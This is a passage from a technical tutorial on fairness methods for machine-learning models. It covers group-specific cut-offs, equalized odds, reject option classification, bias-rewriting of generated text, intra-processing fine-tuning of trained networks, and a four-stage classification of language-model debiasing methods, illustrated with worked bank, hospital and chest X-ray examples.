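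Raising the men's cut-off also makes the true positive rates unequal. Before the change, the bank selected every high earner of either sex. Now it selects both high-earning women but only three of the four high-earning men.

### Equalized odds from the same scores

With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, only the false positive rates differ, at 0 for men and 1/3 for women. M5 is the only low-earning man, so any fixed cut-off gives men a false positive rate of either 0 or 1. To match the women's rate of 1/3 and still select every high earner, the bank has to accept M5, who scored 0.44, with a probability of one third, for example by rolling a die and sending him the offer on a one or a two. On average, men and women then have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, as equalized odds requires.

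The bank has equalised the error rates by making more mistakes about men. The expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to 1.33, and the decisions about women don't change. The bank can't make fewer mistakes about women without rejecting a high earner, because F2 and F3 have the same score and only F3 has a high income. The selection-rate gap also grows from 20 points to about 27, which matches the formula in the first section, (1 − 1/3) × 0.4.

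With randomisation, people with the same score can get different decisions. If two men both score 0.44, the bank rolls the die for each of them, and one may get the offer while the other doesn't. A woman who scores 0.44 has no chance, because the bank randomises only for men. Recording each roll would at least stop a client from reapplying until he gets the offer.

### The curves behind the method

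Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to find the best such rule for any score. The rule may use only a person's score and group, plus a random draw if necessary. To find it, the bank first calculates both error rates for each group at every possible cut-off. Here are some of these rates for the ten clients.

| Cut-off | Men: false positive rate | Men: true positive rate | Women: false positive rate | Women: true positive rate |
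|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at each cut-off. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this graph. The first row of the table meets this requirement with a single cut-off of 0.91, so the bank would not need to know anyone's sex, but it would reject three of the six high earners.

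Randomising between two cut-offs can reach every point on the straight line between their points on the curve. If the bank uses 0.50 for a random two thirds of men and 0.30 for the rest, men have a false positive rate of 1/3 and a true positive rate of 1. This has the same effect as rolling the die for M5. Each group can therefore reach the whole region under its curve, plus any dents that a straight line can bridge, which together are called the convex hull.

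The bank then looks for the cheapest point that lies in every group's region. If false positives and false negatives cost the same, this is the women's current point, with 1.33 expected mistakes. If a false positive costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false negative, the single cut-off of 0.91 is cheaper because its three mistakes are all false negatives.

The best point always lies on the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group that the model predicts worst limits the accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the loss falls on the company, which can pay for better data, rather than on the poorly predicted group, which can't. But until the company does so, equalising may do nothing except make decisions worse for the other group.

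This is easiest to see if the hospital's vendor sends flags instead of scores. The hospital then has to choose four probabilities, one for keeping a flag and one for adding a flag in each group. Suppose the tool flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in group A, but 80% and 20% in group B. The hospital can equalise the rates by cancelling one in eight of group A's flags at random and flagging one in eight of its unflagged patients:

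true positive rate = 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8

false positive rate = 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2

Group B gains nothing from this, and some sick patients in group A lose care they would have received. A hospital would do better to have clinicians review group B's cases more closely, even though the groups' error rates would remain unequal for longer.

### Equal opportunity and its price

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. If the scores are fine-grained enough, the bank can meet it without randomisation by moving each group's cut-off until the rates match. For the ten clients, a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone already satisfies it.

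Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering borrowers in four racial groups, to estimate what each measure costs a lender. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The most profitable policy sets a separate cut-off for each group, at the score where that chance is 82%.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
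|---|---|
| One cut-off for all groups | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single cut-off costs the lender almost nothing, but among people who would repay, Black people are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reverses this difference. Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it also stops the lender from using the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. It makes loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

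The percentages shouldn't guide a real lender's budget, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a new loan. They did this to make the differences between the measures easier to see. The order of the last three policies is more informative, although it also depends on how much the groups' default rates differ.

### Allowing a small difference

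Exact equality is often more than an organisation needs. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let the groups' error rates differ by up to a chosen limit r. Each group now has its own point in its own region, and the bank has to

minimise c₁ × FPR × P(Y = 0) + c₂ × (1 − TPR) × P(Y = 1)

subject to |FPR for group a − FPR for group b| ≤ r and |TPR for group a − TPR for group b| ≤ r, for every pair of groups

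FPR and TPR without a group are the rates for the whole population, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. This is a linear program, meaning the unknown rates are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and Cruz and Hardt published a free package for this one.

With r = 0.05 and equal costs, the best solution for the ten clients accepts M5 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3, and F2 and F3 with probability 0.9 instead of always. The false positive rates are then 25% for men and 30% for women, and the true positive rates are 100% and 95%. The expected number of mistakes falls from 1.33 to 1.25, but chance now affects the decisions for three people instead of one. In an example plotted by Cruz and Hardt, the same limit of 0.05 makes randomisation unnecessary. A bank that objects to random decisions should therefore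 check the solution rather than assume that a looser limit will remove them.

### Reject option classification

Another method changes only the decisions about which the model is least certain. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, assume that a biased decision-maker judges people on merit, then adds a little to the men's scores or subtracts a little from the women's. This bias changes decisions only near the cut-off, so they correct decisions there. The bank sets aside the model's answer for everyone who scores between 0.5 − η and 0.5 + η, then accepts the women in this band and rejects the men. With η = 0.2, nothing changes among the ten clients, because the bank already accepts F2 and F3 and rejects M5. With η = 0.3, the band includes M4, and the result is the same as raising the men's cut-off to 0.8. For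 a single model, the method is always equivalent to using separate cut-offs of 0.5 + η for men and 0.5 − η for women. By default, the version in IBM's AIF360 toolkit tries 100 cut-offs and 50 band widths, with a target selection-rate gap of at most 5 points. Another version uses several models and sets aside the cases on which they disagree. Neither version helps a woman whose score is far too low because the model learned from biased records to underrate people like her.

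### When nobody has recorded the group

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use a closed language model to estimate a new person's group when it is unknown. To predict income, they ask the model whether the person earns more than $50,000 and then, for each possible answer, which race the person is likely to be. They use the replies' log-probabilities to calculate a probability for every combination of race and income. They then correct these probabilities using labelled examples and train a small, fair classifier on them. The approach is both post-processing and in-processing, because it adjusts the language model's outputs by training a second model, and two of the three fairness algorithms they tested are in-processing methods.

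An estimated group can be used in place of a recorded one. As a simplified example, suppose an employer adds 0.2 times the probability that an applicant is a woman to each applicant's score, and accepts everyone above 0.6. An applicant with a score of 0.5 and a 90% probability of being a woman gets 0.68 and is accepted, while one with the same score but a 10% probability gets 0.52 and is rejected. A man whose CV resembles a typical woman's would also receive the bonus, which is the distortion Lipton and colleagues found in group-blind methods.

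On the Adult dataset, the approach reduces each record from 97 columns to four numbers. With fewer than about 1,000 training examples, training on these numbers gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than training on the original columns or on an open model's embeddings. With more examples, the other two caught up, because four numbers leave out useful information. Removing the questions about group made the results worse in nearly all cases. One exception was a set of criminal-justice records, where the language model's answers were a poor guide to race anyway.

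Many of the newest closed models don't return log-probabilities, so an employer might have to ask each question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a probability. The employer would also be estimating a protected attribute to use it in decisions, which raises the same legal problem as estimating race from surnames.

### Editing generated text

If the employer uses a language model to write assessments of applicants, there is no cut-off to move, so post-processing means editing the text before anyone reads it.

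The simplest tools search for listed terms and replace them. The position paper *Position* (2026) gives the example of "aggressive negotiator", which texts use disproportionately for men and a tool could replace with a neutral phrase. Gallegos and colleagues describe more flexible systems. One hides every word that reveals a protected attribute and has a second model rewrite the sentence without it. Another finds the words that contribute most to a stereotype, explains why they are harmful, and asks the language model to replace them while keeping the meaning.

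Neural rewriting trains a model to translate biased sentences into neutral ones. This requires pairs of biased and neutral sentences, which are scarce. Some teams create the pairs by using rules to make gendered sentences neutral, but the results can be awkward. Another team collected sentences that were already gender-fair and added bias to them, so that the model learns to produce sentences people actually wrote.

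Gender-neutral rewriting in English mostly involves changing pronouns and a few nouns, but in French, nouns for people and the words that agree with them often have gendered forms. *GeNRe* (2025) describes a French system that uses collective nouns, which can turn "les soldats" (the soldiers, grammatically masculine) into "l'armée" (the army). This avoids the masculine form but can change the meaning, since "les soldats" may refer to only some of the soldiers in an army.

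Rewriting can also erase important information. If an assessment mentions that an applicant founded a network for Black engineers, a tool that removes references to race would change this to "a network for engineers", and the reader would no longer learn what the applicant achieved. Gallegos and colleagues warn that such removal is itself a form of exclusion, and that deciding what to rewrite is a value judgement.

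They also warn that a detector may flag some groups' style of language more often than others'. For example, an assessment that quotes an applicant's African American English might be rewritten in standard English, as if the dialect were a fault. Gallegos and colleagues cite a related finding that methods for reducing toxic language during generation can make a model stop producing that dialect. The employer should therefore run the detector on harmless text in several dialects and compare how often it flags each one.

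### How well rewriting works

*UnBias-Plus* is a free toolkit from the Vector Institute in Toronto. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models for it to mark biased passages, name the type and severity of the bias, explain each decision and suggest a neutral version. They tested the models on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples of news text, using another language model as the judge for several measures.

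| | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed from biased samples | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Share of biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Recognising unbiased samples (out of 5) | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The smaller model finds more of the biased words but is worse at recognising text that needs no change. Both models leave around 40% of the bias in place and sometimes invent content, which could be serious in an assessment of a job applicant. Radwan and colleagues recommend using the toolkit to assist human reviewers, who can reject its suggestions, and note that a new subject area requires retraining.

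A rewriter can also appear to work only because the same measure is used to guide its edits and evaluate the result. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested this with messages about climate change that language models had written for particular audiences. The test compared 660 pairs of messages for men and women, and 1,980 pairs for different age groups. One model rewrote the messages, and a second helped select which edits to keep. A third model, which was given no information about the edits or the audiences, rated how much the two messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth.

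The simplest policy always rewrote the message in each pair that scored lower on an index of persuasive language, but its benefits did not appear consistently in the independent ratings. A policy that tried editing each message separately and kept the better edit reduced the rated differences more, and rewriting both messages reduced them most. Even the largest reductions were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged over all pairs, including those left unchanged because no edit was acceptable. Edits that narrowed the gap on the persuasion index made the independently rated differences larger, and a second, unrelated evaluator confirmed this.

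The employer should therefore treat a tool's own bias score as weak evidence. It should have people, or at least a model that played no part in the editing, compare assessments of similar men and women before and after rewriting. It should also measure the delay that rewriting adds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, finds that post-processing often slows responses significantly, and that tools that consult an outside knowledge base can introduce errors from it.

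### When to adjust outputs

The main advantage of this stage is that it requires little. An organisation can calculate separate cut-offs for each group using only past scores, group memberships and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues point out that aggregate figures are enough, so a vendor or hospital could share them without releasing individual records. The same code works for any model that produces scores. Large comparisons have found that separate cut-offs match more elaborate methods.

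Hospitals have taken an interest in post-processing for these reasons. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, describe how NYC Health + Hospitals, which serves many disadvantaged patients, checked two classifiers in its medical records system for bias. HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare*, a session at a health-technology conference, presents a project that tested the most frequently cited methods. Adjusting cut-offs was the most effective, greatly reducing the difference in true positive rates while preserving accuracy and the number of alerts. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, recommends adjusting cut-offs when the organisation can't retrain the model, for instance because a vendor supplies it, and reweighing when it can.

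*Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* used the same technique to make a model's accuracy more similar across ethnic groups, while limiting how many long stays it could miss in each group. A hospital using this technique needs to know every new patient's ethnicity. It also needs a cut-off for patients who decline to state their ethnicity and for those whose group is too small to set a reliable one.

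Separate cut-offs also leave the cause of a disparity in place, and past scores, groups and outcomes may not be enough to identify it. Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented situations. In the first, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as a person's driving history, with race or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, the outcome depends only on wealth, which differs between racial groups, and the most accurate score uses wealth alone. The researchers chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both situations. Post-processing therefore makes the same correction in both, although it removes the influence of race in the first and compensates for unequal wealth in the second.

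*Position* makes a similar objection to editing text. A model can express the same bias in endless ways, so a tool that replaces phrases will always miss some. It concludes that developers should change the model itself, which an employer using a closed model can't do.

Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only to organisations that can no longer improve the data or the features. The hospital is in that position from the start, but the bank can still improve its data or features. Before adjusting its model's outputs, the bank should find out why the model predicts one group less well and whether better records would help.

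## Editing a trained network: intra-processing as defined in 2020

An organisation that has the model itself, not just its scores, can edit it after training. An early example is leaf relabelling, from when post-processing still meant changing the model.

### Relabelling the leaves of a tree

Kamiran and colleagues illustrate leaf relabelling with a small decision tree for the ten clients. The tree accepts every native client. It splits the others by whether they have a university degree and accepts those who do, so it has three leaves.

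| Leaf | Clients | Decision | Accuracy lost by flipping it | Gap between men and women afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: natives | M1, M2, M3, F2, F3, F5 | accept | 40 points | 20 points |
| 2: non-native graduates | M4 | accept | 10 points | 0 |
| 3: other non-natives | M5, F1, F4 | reject | 30 points | 0 |

Before any change, the tree accepts four men and three women, a gap of 20 points, and predicts nine of the ten incomes correctly. Suppose the bank wants a gap of at most 5 points. For each leaf, the method divides the reduction in the gap by the accuracy lost, and it flips the leaf with the highest ratio. Leaves 2 and 3 would both close the gap, but flipping leaf 2 costs one correct prediction and flipping leaf 3 costs three, so the bank flips leaf 2. (Kamiran and colleagues print a reduction of 10 points for each of these leaves, although their own ten clients give 20. Leaf 2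 wins either way.)

The result is the same natives-only rule that the fair splitting criterion produced when it protected only sex. M4 loses his offer, and the gap between natives and non-natives grows from 75 to 100 points.

On the Adult dataset, leaf relabelling reduced the gap between men and women from 16.65 points, for an ordinary tree, to 0. Kamiran and colleagues see an advantage over cleaning the data, because the bank can keep relabelling leaves until the gap on its validation data is gone. But each type of model needs its own procedure, and this one can't be used on a neural network, which has no leaves.

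### A name for fine-tuning towards fairness

Once "post-processing" came to mean adjusting a model's outputs, there was no name for editing the trained model itself. Yet by 2020 many developers were taking large networks that others had trained and fine-tuning them for their own tasks. According to the Abacus.AI blog post *Debiasing facial prediction models with adversarial fine tuning* (2020), retraining such a network for images can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor.

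Savani and colleagues defined an intra-processing method as one that takes a trained network and validation data and returns a fairer network, whether it changes the weights by fine-tuning or in some other way. Unlike in-processing, it doesn't need the network's original training data.

The 2020 paper gives the example of a local court that uses a model to predict reoffending. For legal or licensing reasons, the court may never see the developer's training data, which rules out pre- and in-processing. But it can track reoffending among its own defendants and use those records as validation data. Different courts may also prefer different fairness measures, and each could adjust its own copy of the model. This works only if the licence gives the court access to the model's weights.

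Before adopting the name "intra-processing", Abacus.AI described the same three algorithms as "post-hoc" in another post, *Post hoc methods for debiasing neural networks* (June 2020). A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called them "post-processing/post-hoc". Another reviewer lowered the paper's score after learning of *Multiaccuracy*, a 2019 paper that also uses validation data to correct a finished model and so tackles "essentially the same problem". Multiaccuracy treats the model as a black box, whereas Savani and colleagues change its weights. The criticism is still partly fair, and leaf relabelling is older than both methods. The paper's main novelty was a category based on the access to the model that developers need.

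### What the methods try to maximise

All three algorithms look for weights that score well on the same objective:

score = performance, if |bias| < ε

score = 0, otherwise

In the experiments, the researchers set ε to 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and measured performance by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly, so random guessing gives 50%. Bias can be any measure of the difference between two groups. They used the selection-rate gap, the difference in true positive rates, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

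A network with a balanced accuracy of 70% and a gap of 4 points therefore scores 0.70, while one with 90% and a gap of 6 points scores 0. This scoring suits an organisation with a firm limit, but it makes the search harder. Every network over the limit scores 0, however far over it is. The gap also changes in jumps, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no decisions. Ordinary training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights helps most, but this score has no useful gradient.

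### Random perturbation

The simplest algorithm does without gradients:

1. Multiply every weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. A weight of 0.50 might become 0.55 or 0.47.
2. Choose the cut-off that gives the changed network its highest score on the validation data. Everyone gets the same cut-off.
3. Keep the network if it beats the best one so far.
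4. Go back to the original weights and repeat.

In a separate experiment, Savani and colleagues made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of ten networks and fitted a simple linear model that predicted the selection-rate gap from the random multipliers. The model explained about 86% of the variation in the gap. A small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the bias, so some random changes reduce it by happening to alter those weights.

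These weights differed across the ten networks, even though all had the same design. So a bank can't learn from one network which weights to edit in another, and it has to repeat the search whenever it retrains.

### Layer-wise optimisation

The second algorithm uses earlier results to choose which weights to try, instead of guessing blindly. It scores some weights, then fits a set of small regression trees to predict the scores of weights it hasn't tried. It then tests weights that look promising or whose scores are still very uncertain, and updates its predictions.

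Searching over all of a network's weights at once would take too long, so the algorithm works on one layer at a time. It starts from the original network for each layer and returns the version with the best score, in which only one layer has changed. If the bias is spread over several layers, changing one layer may not be enough.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

The third algorithm trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate the bias. The critic takes the activations just before the original network's last layer for a whole batch of people and returns a single number, the estimated bias for that batch. Unlike the bias itself, this estimate changes smoothly when the weights change, so the algorithm can use gradients again.

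Training alternates between two steps. First the algorithm draws random batches from the validation data, measures the real gap in each, and trains the critic to predict it. Then it holds the critic fixed and fine-tunes the original network to reduce

max{1, 1 + λ(|b| − ε + δ)} × prediction error

where b is the critic's estimate, δ is a safety margin, and λ sets how harshly to punish bias. Take ε = 0.05 with the invented settings δ = 0.01 and λ = 10. Up to an estimated gap of 4 points, the multiplier is 1 and the network simply learns to predict well. At 14 points the multiplier is 2, so the same prediction errors cost twice as much, and the network can reduce the total by narrowing the gap.

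Zhang and colleagues train a network from scratch against an adversary trained to predict each person's protected attribute. Savani and colleagues converted this method to intra-processing by starting from a trained network and taking smaller training steps. The same conversion may work for other in-processing methods, as long as they can be used with any network design and don't require special starting weights.

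### What the first experiments found

Savani and colleagues used three tabular datasets, Adult, COMPAS (criminal defendants) and Bank Marketing (customers a Portuguese bank telephoned to sell a product), and CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. None of the tests involved a language model.

They first trained ten networks per table, each with starting weights set by a different random seed. The figures below are standard deviations across the ten networks, in percentage points.

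| Dataset | Protected attribute | Selection-rate gap | Difference in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Bank Marketing | age | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS | race | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The researchers describe the spread in bias as ten times the spread in accuracy, which is roughly right for the bank data but too high for COMPAS. On the bank data, the average difference in true positive rates was below 1 point, so many of the ten networks must have met a 5-point limit without any correction, though some probably missed it. An organisation that has the resources to retrain might train several networks and keep the fairest one that is accurate enough, provided it checks the result on fresh data.

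In the main comparison on tabular data, each method was run on five networks, with settings adjusted so that each took about 30 minutes. The intra-processing methods did better on average than three post-processing methods, including reject option classification and equalized odds, sometimes even on the measure that a post-processing method targets. Random perturbation was hard to beat on these small networks. Because the tables had too few rows, a network could meet the 5-point limit on the validation data but not on the test data.

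The CelebA experiment compared lighter and darker skin tones, which another classifier had estimated from the photographs. The researchers took a network pretrained on a general image collection and fine-tuned only its final layers to predict whether a person looks young. They applied each method to three versions of this network with different random seeds. Balanced accuracy was 90.5% to 91.7% after adversarial fine-tuning, 77.7% to 80.1% after random perturbation and 75.0% to 88.9% after layer-wise optimisation.

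These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Equalized odds post-processing scored highest, at about 98%. A score counts only if the bias was below 0.05, so the researchers' conclusion that intra-processing performed best can hold for CelebA only if equalized odds left a bias of 0.05 or more. Adversarial fine-tuning scored higher than the uncorrected network, which reached about 82%, but some of that gain may have come from the extra training on the task rather than from the treatment of bias. The conference version of the paper gives the same three adversarial scores for a different task, recognising smiles, so one of the versions probably mislabels them.

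Savani and colleagues add two caveats to the overall comparison. Their own methods directly targeted the objective used for the ranking, while each post-processing method targeted its own fairness measure. Intra-processing is also inherently more powerful because it can change the weights. They recommend post-processing where the weights are unavailable or computing time is short, and intra-processing where performance matters more.

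One reviewer asked how much validation data the methods need. If they need a lot, the organisation could use those data to train a fair network from scratch. A later study of medical images partly answered this question.

### Correcting chest X-ray classifiers

Hospitals often adopt a model that another hospital trained on different patients. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) proposes that each hospital correct the model on its own data, for whichever groups matter there. The corrected network then needs no information about a new patient's group.

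Their two methods replace the critic with a simple formula. It uses the difference in average scores, which changes smoothly with the weights, in place of the difference in selection rates. For the ten bank clients, the men's average score is 0.80 and the women's is 0.47, so the formula gives 0.33, while the actual difference in selection rates is 0.20. For true positive rates, the formula compares only people with a positive label. High-earning men average 0.89 and high-earning women 0.79, a difference of 0.10, although the actual true positive rates are equal at a cut-off of 0.5. The formula can therefore show the direction of a useful change, but not the point at which the bank should stop.

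The first method, bias gradient descent, fine-tunes the network in small steps to bring the stand-in for the gap towards zero. This step does not optimise for accuracy, so the method repeatedly measures the real gap and the balanced accuracy, and returns the version with the smallest gap among those above a minimum balanced accuracy. Savani and colleagues instead set a limit on bias and maximise performance within it.

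The second method, pruning, removes some of a network's units, the small calculators that make up each layer. It calculates how much the stand-in would change if each unit's value rose slightly, switches off the units that contribute most to the gap, and recalculates.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested both methods on tabular data and on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from 65,379 patients. For the X-rays, they compared men with women using a network that detects an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart), and white with Hispanic patients using one that detects pneumonia. Each cell below gives the gap between groups in percentage points, then the balanced accuracy, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. The gap is in selection rates for the two tabular datasets and in true positive rates for the X-rays.

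| Method | Adult, sex | Bank Marketing, age | X-rays, sex | X-rays, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32 / 82% | 18 / 86% | 5 / 77% | 14 / 73% |
| Random perturbation | 4 / 60% | 3 / 60% | 3 / 75% | 11 / 71% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 3 / 56% | 5 / 61% | 4 / 73% | 13 / 70% |
| Pruning | 4 / 56% | 2 / 84% | 0 / 76% | 9 / 71% |
| Bias gradient descent | 1 / 66% | 4 / 86% | 1 / 76% | 8 / 71% |
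| Reject option (post-processing) | 4 / 79% | 8 / 66% | 5 / 75% | 7 / 65% |
| Equalized odds (post-processing) | 9 / 73% | 6 / 70% | 1 / 75% | 0 / 70% |

On the bank data, pruning and adversarial fine-tuning, the two new methods, nearly closed the gap with almost no loss of balanced accuracy, while both post-processing methods lost at least 16 points. On Adult, the new methods left networks that were barely better than guessing, and reject option classification was clearly the best choice. Marcinkevičs and colleagues attribute this difference to the state of the original network. In tests on artificial data, their methods lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce the bias when the initial bias was high. In such cases, they recommend post-processing or retraining from scratch.

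Results also differed between the two X-ray tasks. For sex, pruning and bias gradient descent removed a small gap and kept nearly all the accuracy. For ethnicity, they left more than half of a large gap, which only equalized odds closed. A second type of network gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The methods may have overfitted the pneumonia validation set, which had only about 1,000 images. Ethnicity is also harder to detect from an X-ray than sex, so a network that never receives the attribute has more difficulty compensating for it. Patients also reported their own ethnicity, so the records may contain errors.

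A hospital that chooses equalized odds needs to know every new patient's ethnicity, and even then its results may differ from the average. The ethnic gap had a standard deviation of 6 points across the 20 divisions, so a single hospital could easily have a gap of several points in either direction.

Adversarial fine-tuning did worse here than in the original paper. It barely changed the gap in either X-ray task. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suspect that its critic, which has many weights of its own, overfitted the validation data. A hospital with about a thousand cases should probably try the simpler methods first and set some cases aside for a final test.

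### Later work under other names

Researchers have continued to edit trained models for fairness, but many don't call it intra-processing.

*FYC* (2026) fine-tunes networks that detect deepfakes (images faked with AI). It aims to make false positives, real photographs flagged as fake, equally common across groups. Each round first shifts the weights in a direction that widens the gap in false positive rates, then trains from there. An earlier version of the technique used the selection-rate gap instead. *FYC* argues that a detector can close that gap by flagging every group equally often, whether or not the flags are right. Only the false positive measure proved reliable on all four network designs tested.

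Some methods change only the last one or two layers of the network. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) fine-tunes the last layer on a version of the data that balances the groups. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) covers models that predict a quantity. It adjusts the second-to-last layer for fairness, then recalculates the last layer to recover accuracy. The recalculation needs no iterative training because it has an exact solution, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the values that enter the last layer and Y holds the true outcomes.

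The 2013 usage of "post-processing" is still in use for decision trees. Bagriacik and Otero (2025) apply the term to removing branches from a trained tree based on both fairness and errors.

| Work | What it changes in a trained model | What it calls the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and colleagues | the labels of a tree's leaves | post-processing |
| Bagriacik and Otero | the branches of a tree | post-processing |
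| *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* | the weights of two layers | post-processing |
| *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* | the weights of the last layer | in-processing |
| Marcinkevičs and colleagues | weights or whole units | intra-processing |

A bank that wants to correct a finished model should therefore search under all three names and check what each method starts from. A search for "intra-processing" alone will also turn up language-model methods in the 2023 sense, which don't change the weights. For image models, the software toolkit DetoxAI includes all three algorithms by Savani and colleagues as well as reject option classification, so a developer can compare them. According to its documentation, many of the toolkit's methods are slow without a graphics processor.

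## Sorting language-model methods into four stages

Gallegos and colleagues, who gave "intra-processing" its 2023 sense, sorted methods for reducing bias in language models into four stages.

### Why three stages fitted language models poorly

The three-stage scheme suits the bank, which collects records, trains a model once and gets one score per client. Language models usually involve more organisations. A developer trains a general model on a vast amount of text, and many deployers then adapt it to their own tasks. When a firm removes stereotypes from its fine-tuning data, it acts before its own training run but after the developer's. "Before training" and "after training" are therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whose training is meant.

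Text generation adds another place to intervene. A credit model computes one score for each person, whereas a language model writing a 300-token assessment selects 300 tokens in sequence, and each becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. If a model has written "The nurse finished the shift and then", a firm that runs it could lower the score of "she" before the model picks the next token. This isn't in-processing, because it involves no training, nor is it post-processing in the usual sense, because the output isn't finished.

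Gallegos and colleagues distinguish local from global bias. Local bias appears in the probabilities of single words, for example when a model assigns different probabilities to the next word after "The man was known for" than after "The woman was known for". Global bias is a property of a whole passage, such as a more negative tone toward one group. A program that runs during generation can correct local bias directly because it has the probabilities of all the possible next words. A program that edits finished text lacks these probabilities but can take the whole passage into account.

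### The thirteen mechanisms

Gallegos and colleagues define each stage by what a method modifies. Pre-processing means "modifying model inputs", which covers prompts as well as training data. In-training means "modifying the optimization process", intra-processing means "modifying inference behavior", and post-processing means "modifying model outputs". They divide the four stages into thirteen mechanisms.

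| Stage | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Data augmentation | add copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped |
| | Data filtering and reweighting | hide words that often appear next to a group's name |
| | Data generation | write dialogues in which a speaker apologises for an offensive remark |
| | Instruction tuning | put a positive adjective about a country before the prompt |
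| | Projection-based mitigation | remove the part of an embedding that reveals gender |
| In-training | Architecture modification | insert small new layers and train only those |
| | Loss function modification | penalise the model for preferring "he" to "she" |
| | Selective parameter updating | fine-tune less than 1% of the weights |
| | Filtering model parameters | set some of the weights to zero |
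| Intra-processing | Decoding strategy modification | block listed words while the model writes |
| | Weight redistribution | change how widely the model spreads its attention across a sentence |
| | Modular debiasing networks | attach a separate component that removes gender information |
| Post-processing | Rewriting | replace "mothers" with "parents" in the finished text |

"Instruction tuning" usually means fine-tuning a model on pairs of instructions and answers. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses the term that way, but Gallegos and colleagues use it to mean adding something in front of the model's input.

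Of the thirteen mechanisms, an employer that uses a closed model can normally apply only rewriting and instruction tuning that needs just a written prompt.

### How the definition changed

Savani and colleagues defined intra-processing as turning a trained model and a dataset into a new model, "typically by updating or augmenting the weights of the original model". Gallegos and colleagues say they follow this definition, but they describe intra-processing methods as ones that "modify the model's behavior without further training or fine-tuning". This wording excludes fine-tuning, the main use for which Savani and colleagues created the category.

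Adversarial fine-tuning, which uses gradients to update a network's weights, is the clearest case of a method whose stage depends on the definitions used. It is intra-processing in the 2020 sense but in-training under Gallegos and colleagues' definition, because all in-training methods "change model parameters via gradient-based training updates". Bias gradient descent, which Marcinkevičs and colleagues used to correct chest X-ray classifiers, moves to in-training for the same reason.

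Random perturbation and layer-wise optimisation are harder to place because they change the weights without gradients. Gallegos and colleagues count "post hoc model parameter modifications" as intra-processing, so both could stay in that category. But both test many sets of weights on labelled data and keep the best, which some people would call training.

The new boundary probably reflects how people work with language models. Few organisations train one from scratch, so many in-training methods in the survey fine-tune a trained model. If all of these counted as intra-processing, few methods would remain in the in-training stage. The drawback is that "in-training" now covers both building a model from scratch and correcting a finished one, which can differ enormously in cost. A firm with an open-weight model and a small budget should therefore check whether each in-training method can start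 from a trained model.

### Three questions for placing a method

Stage names are easier to use after answering three questions about a method:

1. What does it change?
2. When does it make the change?
3. What access does it need?

| Stage | What changes | When | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | training data or prompts | before training, or before each request | the dataset, or the model's interface |
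| In-training | weights, by gradient updates | during training or fine-tuning | the weights and enough computing power to train them |
| Intra-processing, 2023 sense | how a trained model computes or chooses tokens | after training and before the text is finished | a copy of the model that the organisation runs itself |
| Post-processing | finished text | after generation | the outputs |
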